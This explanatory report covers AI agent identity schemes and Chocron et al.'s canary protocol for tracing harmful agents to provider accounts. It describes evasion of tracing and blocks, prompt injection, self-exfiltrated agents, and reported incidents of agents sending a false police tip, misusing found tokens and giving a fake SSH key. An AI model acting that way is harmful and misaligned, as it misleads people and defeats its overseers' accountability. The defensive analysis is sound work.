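Adoption figures are patchy and come mostly from companies that sell related products. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and gets about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. But the security company Arkose Labs found that personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026). Both figures can be right because the directory lists services, including ordinary web crawlers, while Arkose measured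 how personal agents behave.

Signed payments are also at an early stage. Mao and colleagues found that in early 2026 AP2 had no widely adopted implementation and that the most mature system was the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet in December for its US Pro subscribers. An agent can complete purchases with it, but The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents* says the user approves each transaction.

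### How the schemes handle difficult cases

If fifty subagents all carry tokens that name Ana, a service can count their requests together, which a provider can't do when an operator splits a task over unconnected accounts. The tokens help less when agents with separate permissions work together. For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer records and another to send email. If the first passes the records to the second, which emails them out, they leak the data even though each stays within its permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Such a system needs access to both agents' actions, which is realistic inside one company but not across the web.

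An agent's token can be bound to a private key, as in a device-bound login, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. With this protection, OpenAI's agents couldn't have used the 14 tokens they found in a public dataset.

Binding doesn't help if an attacker controls the agent itself. Kasselman and colleagues propose keeping credentials out of the language model's reach, so that hidden instructions can't make the model reveal them. But the instructions could still make the model place an order, and the surrounding software would attach a valid signature to it.

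**Agents in an ordinary browser.** An agent that works in its user's own browser uses the user's existing session and may never present a token of its own. Maynard, in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, says that Meta's Muse and another agent, Instinct, work this way. OpenAI's Dots sign their requests when they run in the cloud but not when they run on a customer's computer, and OpenAI advises customers whose Dot gets blocked to have it try from their own computer. An agent that is blocked after identifying itself can thus get past the block by no longer identifying itself.

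**Operators who lie.** A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a token, but the statements in the token may be false. An operator could register a well-behaved agent and later replace its model with a malicious one. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the model and monitoring whether the agent's behaviour still matches it. Monitoring can detect a change only after the agent has acted, so an agent that does its harm in one action could finish before the change is noticed.

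An operator can also lie about the person behind the agent, using a stolen passport or paying somebody to sign. KYAPay, one of several "know your agent" schemes, extends customer identity checks to agents and puts the verified identity and payment details into one token, so an agent can sign up and pay at a new service in one step. This is convenient for honest users, but it makes the original identity check more important, because a fraudster who passes it once can use the verified identity at many services.

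An agent that has copied itself out of its operator's control has nobody to sign a delegation token for it. It could use a stolen token until the owner revoked it, create its own decentralised identifier, or pay an accomplice to vouch for it. No identity scheme can give such an agent a responsible person, but if a cloud company required a current delegation from a verified person, the agent would have to steal or buy one to rent a server. This is probably the most useful thing identity schemes can do against such an agent, and it works only if services refuse agents that have no delegation.

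### Why a valid credential doesn't prove good conduct

Ana's token proves that she let an agent spend up to $50. The subagent could use it to buy a sleeping bag made for a child, or fall for a fake review and buy a useless one, and either order would pass every check. Blackburn and colleagues point out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after the person who sponsored it has lost the authority to do so.

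More detailed permissions can catch some of these mistakes. South and colleagues distinguish permission to use particular resources, such as a folder or an account, from permission to do particular tasks. Ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources, but limits on tasks are harder to enforce because people express them in everyday language, and a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. South and colleagues therefore suggest having a language model translate the user's instructions into precise resource limits for the user to approve. But the user might miss a mistake in the translation.

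Credentials wouldn't have prevented the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. Even with a flawless identity and permission to submit web forms, the agent could have sent the same tip. But the police would have known at once that it came from an AI agent run by Anthropic, instead of learning this from the company more than two months later. When an operator means no harm, this faster identification is the main benefit of an identity scheme.

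Recorded permissions may also clarify who has to pay. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, someone can be bound by an agent's unauthorised acts if outsiders reasonably believe the agent has permission. South and colleagues think verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. This could protect users as well as shops. If the shop accepted a $300 order on a token with a $50 limit, Ana could show that she never authorised it.

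### Refusing agents that don't identify themselves

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that harmful agents won't use them, so the schemes would mainly identify the agents that cause the least trouble. A criminal has no reason to attach his name to an attack, and an escaped agent has no responsible person to identify.

Supporters can reply that services don't need criminals to cooperate. If enough honest agents carry credentials, a service can refuse or restrict agents without them. An attacker then has to accept limited access or get a credential, which costs money and might reveal his identity. South thinks this could lead to a two-tier web in which trusted agents get more access than anonymous ones.

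Some companies are already restricting agents. When Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, one of its complaints was that the agent didn't identify itself. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on October 13, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps the same week, Maynard reports. But the banks are refusing agents rather than checking their credentials, and a bank that blocks all outside agents gives them no reason to carry credentials.

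Refusing unidentified software works best where people rarely connect by hand. A company that offers its data only to other programs can require a signed token with every request. On an ordinary website, an agent using a browser can look just like a person, so the site can't refuse unidentified software without sometimes refusing people. To avoid this, the site would have to make people prove that they are human, and even then a person could pass the check and hand the session to an agent.

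### What identification costs

An identity provider that handles every login can see which services a person's agents visit. Agents may visit far more services in a day than the person would, so the resulting profile could be very detailed. South and colleagues warn that such a provider could become a single point of surveillance. The provider could give each service a different code for the same person, which would stop services from using the code to link their records, but a user banned by one service would then look new to the others.

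A *zero-knowledge proof* could hide more, by showing that a verified person stands behind an agent without revealing who it is. Each person could have only one valid proof for each service, so replacement accounts would stay hard to get and bans would still work. But the threat of prosecution would not work, because p, the chance of being identified, is close to zero if nobody can ever learn the person's name. A scheme could let the issuer reveal the name under a court order, but users would then have to trust the issuer and the courts that can give it orders. How much anonymity agents should have therefore depends on whether a service wants to exclude offenders or have them punished.

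Anonymity matters to many honest people too. A police tip site that demanded verified identities might have stopped Anthropic's agent, but it would also have put off witnesses who feared the murderer. People without identity documents would lose access unless services accepted other evidence.

Identification may also hurt competition. A site that can recognise an agent can block it for belonging to a rival. Established companies can get their agents into directories and negotiate access, but somebody who runs an open-weight model at home has no well-known company to vouch for it. Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a domain sign requests, but website operators have little reason to trust an unfamiliar domain. South also worries that each vendor will build its own identity system, which would force developers to support all of them.

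These burdens are easier to justify when an agent moves money or rents powerful computers than when it reads a public web page. Requiring every agent to identify itself everywhere would impose them on a lot of harmless activity.

### Limiting the action itself

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends preparing for agents that never identify themselves. When an agent does provide evidence of identity, the service should check who runs it and what its user allowed. Before any action with serious consequences, the service should also apply its own safeguards, with or without that evidence. These could include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

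In Loosemore's view, a valid login shows that somebody controls the account, but not that a person performed the action. If Ana's subagent had used her browser session instead of a token, the shop could still have capped orders at $50 and sent a message to her phone before accepting anything larger. Both are behaviour-based safeguards, so they don't need a token from the agent.

Services can set different limits for different actions. In an example from the fraud-prevention company SEON, cited by The Paypers, a bank lets an agent check a balance without disturbing the customer but requires further proof of identity before an unusually large withdrawal. Maynard similarly recommends that shops let agents browse their catalogues but examine every attempt the agents make to pay.

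A confirmation is useful only if a person considers it. South describes an agent that manages an advertising budget and turns one instruction into hundreds of actions within seconds. Anyone who received hundreds of approval requests would soon approve them without reading, so services have to save confirmations for unusual or irreversible actions. The request should also go to a separate device, because an agent that controls the user's browser could click "yes" itself.

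Spending caps don't fully solve the identity problem, because one actor can control many accounts. A limit of $50 a day protects each customer fairly well, but a thief with 1,000 stolen accounts could still spend $50,000 a day. An agent that opens its own accounts can multiply its allowance in the same way unless each account takes some money or effort to obtain.

Other harms can't be limited by capping an amount. Once OpenAI's agents had read Hugging Face's source code, the company couldn't reverse the disclosure the way a shop can refund a sleeping bag. A single false tip can mislead the police even if the service limits how many tips each visitor may send. When an unidentified agent does this kind of harm, investigators have to trace it from whatever records the service and the model provider have kept.

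## Tracing a harmful agent back to an account after the act

When an unidentified agent does harm, the victim knows what it did and when, while the model provider knows which account made each model call but not what the agent then did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron et al.) studies how to link an agent's observed behaviour to the account behind its model calls, a problem it calls *agent attribution*. Identifying the person behind the account is a separate step, which depends on how well the provider checked its customer's identity.

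A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into the text a model writes. It can show at best which model wrote a scam message, not which account sent it, because thousands of customers may use that model. In the method of Chocron and colleagues, somebody instead places distinctive content, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, and the provider searches its logs for that content to find the account. Unlike an identity scheme, this doesn't require the agent to present anything beforehand.

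### The protocol step by step

If a price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service, the victim can complain to an authority, such as a police force, that providers have agreed to deal with. The authority generates a random code, has the victim add it to the page that the agent keeps requesting, and notes when the agent collects it. The operator's software then passes the page to the model, so the code appears in the provider's log of that call.

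The authority may not know which provider hosts the model, so it might have to send the code and the time to several providers. Each searches only the sessions active around that time. If one finds the code, it can warn the operator itself or give the authority the account details for further investigation. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers search honestly and don't tip off the operator.

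If a scam agent is messaging someone, an investigator can take over the conversation and put the signal in a reply. An agent that chooses its own targets is harder to reach, because the authority has to predict where it will go next. If the agent is working through a company's staff list, for example, the authority can prepare the next employee for contact. It can also plant marked files or pages, with an alert that records when something opens them.

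Some evidence suggests that agents take this kind of bait. In *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), the security company Thinkst describes a fake server it sells that offers to help any agent that finds it. Thinkst says agents fell for its decoys every time on its own test networks. The server also asks agents to identify themselves, but one agent replied with an SSH key (a login key for remote computers) that didn't exist. An intruder's answers are therefore poor evidence of who runs it, but the exchange still gives investigators an exact time and some text to search for.

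### Exact text and meaning

A *lexical canary* is an exact piece of text, such as a random code, that the provider can find in its logs with an ordinary text search. The authority doesn't always have to plant one, because a passage the agent has already read also works if it is long enough to be unique in the logs from that period. But a hostile operator can run software that strips out codes or rewords everything before the model reads it.

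A *semantic canary* is a recognisable feature of meaning or style. Someone in a chat might keep conceding a point and then taking it back, or mention specific street names in every message. A web page might combine a countdown with a warning that stock is running out. These features can survive rewording, and the provider can train a classifier to find them.

Chocron and colleagues argue that an operator can't remove well-chosen signals without making the agent less useful. A hacking agent needs the filenames in a folder to open the files. A scam agent has to respond to its victim's mood and what she says, or its replies won't make sense. The operator also doesn't know which conversations the authority has joined, so the operator must filter all of them, including those with real victims.

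How well this works depends on how many features the operator is willing to remove. In one of the paper's examples, there are 50 possible features, the authority secretly uses 25 of them, and the provider needs to find 18 of those 25. An operator who removes eight of the 50 escapes only if all eight were among the 25, which has a chance of about 0.2%, or 0.38% by the paper's approximation. Removing 16 raises the chance of escape to about 62%. The argument therefore requires that losing about a third of the features would seriously damage the agent's work. The authority could require fewer matches, but then more innocent sessions would qualify.

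An operator might also replace signals instead of removing them. His software could change every filename to "file 1" or "file 2" before the model reads it, then restore the original name when the model opens a file. The agent could work almost normally, and the planted filenames would never reach the provider. Semantic canaries are harder to replace, because the model often can't do the task without their meaning.

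### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues generated chats and forum threads for 21 legitimate uses, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams. When the agent passed messages on unchanged, text search found nearly every planted code with almost no false matches. Only about 20% of the codes survived when another model reworded the messages first, although the paper's appendix gives a figure of around 60%. The rewording model had instructions to keep reference codes intact, so an operator who wanted to remove them could probably remove more.

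Semantic canaries survived rewording much more often:

| Setting | Signals placed | Matches required | Sessions found, no evasion | Sessions found after rewording | Innocent sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 writing habits | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 page styles | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 page styles | 1 | 100% | 100% | Close to none |

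Marked forum threads were harder to identify than chats because threads are longer and contain more text that can match by accident. To keep false matches to about 1%, the provider had to require a thread to show 13 of the 20 writing habits, and it then found only about 73% of the marked threads.

For the web tests, Chocron and colleagues added codes to 10,000 English pages and tried seven ways agents simplify a page before the model reads it. Codes in the visible text nearly always survived simple clean-up software. When a language model chose what to keep, 52–85% of them survived, depending on the type of code. Codes hidden in the page's source survived much less often, and some clean-up software removed nearly all of them. An authority should therefore avoid hidden codes even when the operator isn't trying to evade anyone.

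The hacking tests used 15 exercises in which an agent had to find a secret string on a vulnerable website. A filter built to remove the planted codes cut the agent's successes from 23 of 45 runs to four, but 77% of the codes in filenames and 50% of those in hidden form fields still got through. At that success rate, an operator who repeated the attack until it worked would need about 11 tries on average, and each try would give the codes another chance to reach the provider's logs. Rewording the pages lowered the success rate less, from 42% to 31%, but didn't hide the semantic canaries.

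These results come from small models. The hacking agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, and a leading model might be much better at filtering out signals while keeping what the agent needs. In the chat tests, models from the Qwen family also wrote the conversations, inserted the signals, reworded them and supplied the data for detecting them. Chocron and colleagues say future tests should mix model families. The experiments also didn't fully test whether an authority could predict an agent's next move, which may be the hardest part of a real investigation.

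Searching for exact text seems to take little computation. Chocron and colleagues timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the tokens that providers already store took about half as long as searching the characters. A million sessions would be 77 times their largest test, but a provider could divide the work among many machines. To search by meaning, the provider also has to run a classifier on every session in the window, or keep some of the model's internal data in case a request arrives.

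### How many innocent sessions would match

A small false-match rate can still implicate many people. Suppose a million sessions are active in the search window, and the authority uses features that each occur by chance in one session in 20. If the features are independent, the expected number of innocent sessions that contain all *k* of them is

1,000,000 × (1/20)^k

This gives about 0.3 false matches for five features and 0.016 for six. But requiring every feature makes the real agent easy to miss. If each feature has an 80% chance of surviving the operator's filter, all five survive only a third of the time. Using more features and allowing some to be missing works better:

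| Features placed | Matches required | Expected false matches in a million sessions | Chance of finding the real session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 30 | 74% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.016 | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.08 | 88% |

Real features are unlikely to be independent. A person who cites authorities may also like Latin phrases and precise figures. If 1,000 of the million sessions involved legal letters, and each of five chosen features appeared in half of those letters, about 31 would contain all five.

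The forum results suggest this is a serious problem. Chocron and colleagues set each detector to flag about 1% of threads by mistake. If the mistakes had been independent, almost no unmarked threads would have set off 13 of the 20 detectors, but about 1% of them did. Either the mistakes clustered in the same threads or the detectors made more of them than intended.

At the 1% false-match rate in the chat tests, a search of a million sessions would return 10,000 innocent ones, while a search of 1,000 would return ten, which staff could check. Knowing the exact minute when the agent read the signal therefore helps a great deal by narrowing the search. The web result is better, but finding no false matches in 7,000 pages is still consistent with a true rate of about one in 2,300, or some 430 in a million sessions.

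Chocron and colleagues want the provider to rank the matches and have people review the best ones, instead of banning accounts automatically on this evidence. If the agent is still active, the authority could also repeat the test with different features and see which account matches again.

### Agents the protocol can't trace

The protocol can't trace a model running on the operator's own hardware, or an agent that has copied its own weights to another machine, because no provider has a log to search. A failed search doesn't prove either of these happened, because the operator may instead have filtered out the signal or used a provider that doesn't take part.

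An operator can also have an open-weight model on his own computer read the marked page and send a hosted model only a narrow technical question, as the lead agents did in Brown and colleagues' attacks with subagents. The signal might then never reach the hosted model. If it reached several accounts, the authority would have to combine the results. Chocron and colleagues leave such campaigns to future work.

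If an agent uses a stolen account, the protocol can work perfectly and still lead to the victim of the theft. With METR's stolen model key, it would have led to METR, which could then have cancelled the key sooner. Tracing and cancelling a stolen key could also cut off an agent with no operator if it depended on that key, at least until it found another.

An agent that has finished won't read a newly planted signal, but the authority can search the provider's logs for something the agent read earlier, such as a distinctive email from the victim. This is possible only if the provider still has those logs.

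### How long providers keep logs

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For its other models, Anthropic doesn't keep the content of API requests by default, according to its *API and data retention*. It may keep sessions for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, but an agent that sends a victim too much traffic might never trigger a flag.

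Keeping logs for 30 days can be too short. Anthropic noticed its agent's false murder tip more than ten weeks after the agent sent it. If an ordinary customer's agent had sent the tip, 30-day logs would have been deleted six weeks before anyone noticed.

Many businesses want providers to keep even less, because their prompts contain confidential information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) announced a system that looks for misuse across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer stores the content, or holds the only keys to it, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of any problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Two weeks later, Anthropic was relaxing the rule after complaints from businesses, according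 to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). The rule is still the default, but Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary exemption for Fable models in their internal applications. It is also introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

If a victim's complaint led to one of these customers, the suspect would control the evidence. An honest company would probably search its own records when asked. OpenAI's automated system might also be able to search those records for a planted code and report only whether the code was there, which would protect most of the customer's privacy.

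Customers need approval for zero retention on OpenAI's models and Anthropic's most capable ones, so most criminals with throwaway accounts presumably wouldn't get it. The logs missing for these models would mainly belong to established businesses. Their agents are more likely to cause harm by accident, and exact-text signals work best for accidental harm. A thief who stole such a business's API key would also get an account whose conversations the provider doesn't normally store. With Anthropic's other models, requests sent by a program may leave no logs to search, whoever the customer is, unless a safety system flagged the session.

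### Who may ask for a search

A canary can identify anyone whose agent reads a page, whether or not the agent has done any harm. A government could put one in a banned news article and ask providers which accounts' agents had read it. A company could do the same to find out who was researching complaints against it.

Chocron and colleagues recognise that their protocol could be used for surveillance and retaliation. They propose accepting requests only from registered bodies with a proper reason to ask, and keeping records that auditors can check. The provider would review each case before revealing a name or punishing anyone, subject to clear rules and legal process. These safeguards depend on the courts and agencies that apply them, and would offer little protection where a government controls both. Chocron and colleagues would also let companies register as authorities, which is easier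 to justify if the provider only warns the operator and doesn't tell the company who the operator is.

Searching by meaning is more intrusive than searching for a random code, because the provider has to analyse what everyone was discussing during the time window. Pfefferkorn's worry about warrants that sweep in people who typed something similar applies here too.

The authority also has to trust a provider that reports no match, since nobody else can see the logs. The provider may itself be the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion.

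### Comparison with ordinary investigation

The ChatGPT warrant that Pfefferkorn discusses already relied on the distinctive text of a suspect's prompts, which is close to a lexical canary. Investigators can also trace payments and network addresses, or question witnesses. Unlike the protocol, these methods can work when the operator runs the model on his own hardware.

Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases but don't think it can handle large numbers of them. Even with two expert companies working on it, the Hugging Face intrusion took a week to attribute after the attack ended. A person harassed by a bot will rarely get that much help. If tracing became routine, operators would also have more reason to pay for precautions.

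The protocol speeds up the search for an account, but not the legal process for obtaining a customer's name. It should therefore save the most time when nobody needs the name. A provider that traces the price-monitoring agent can contact its operator or suspend the account the same day.
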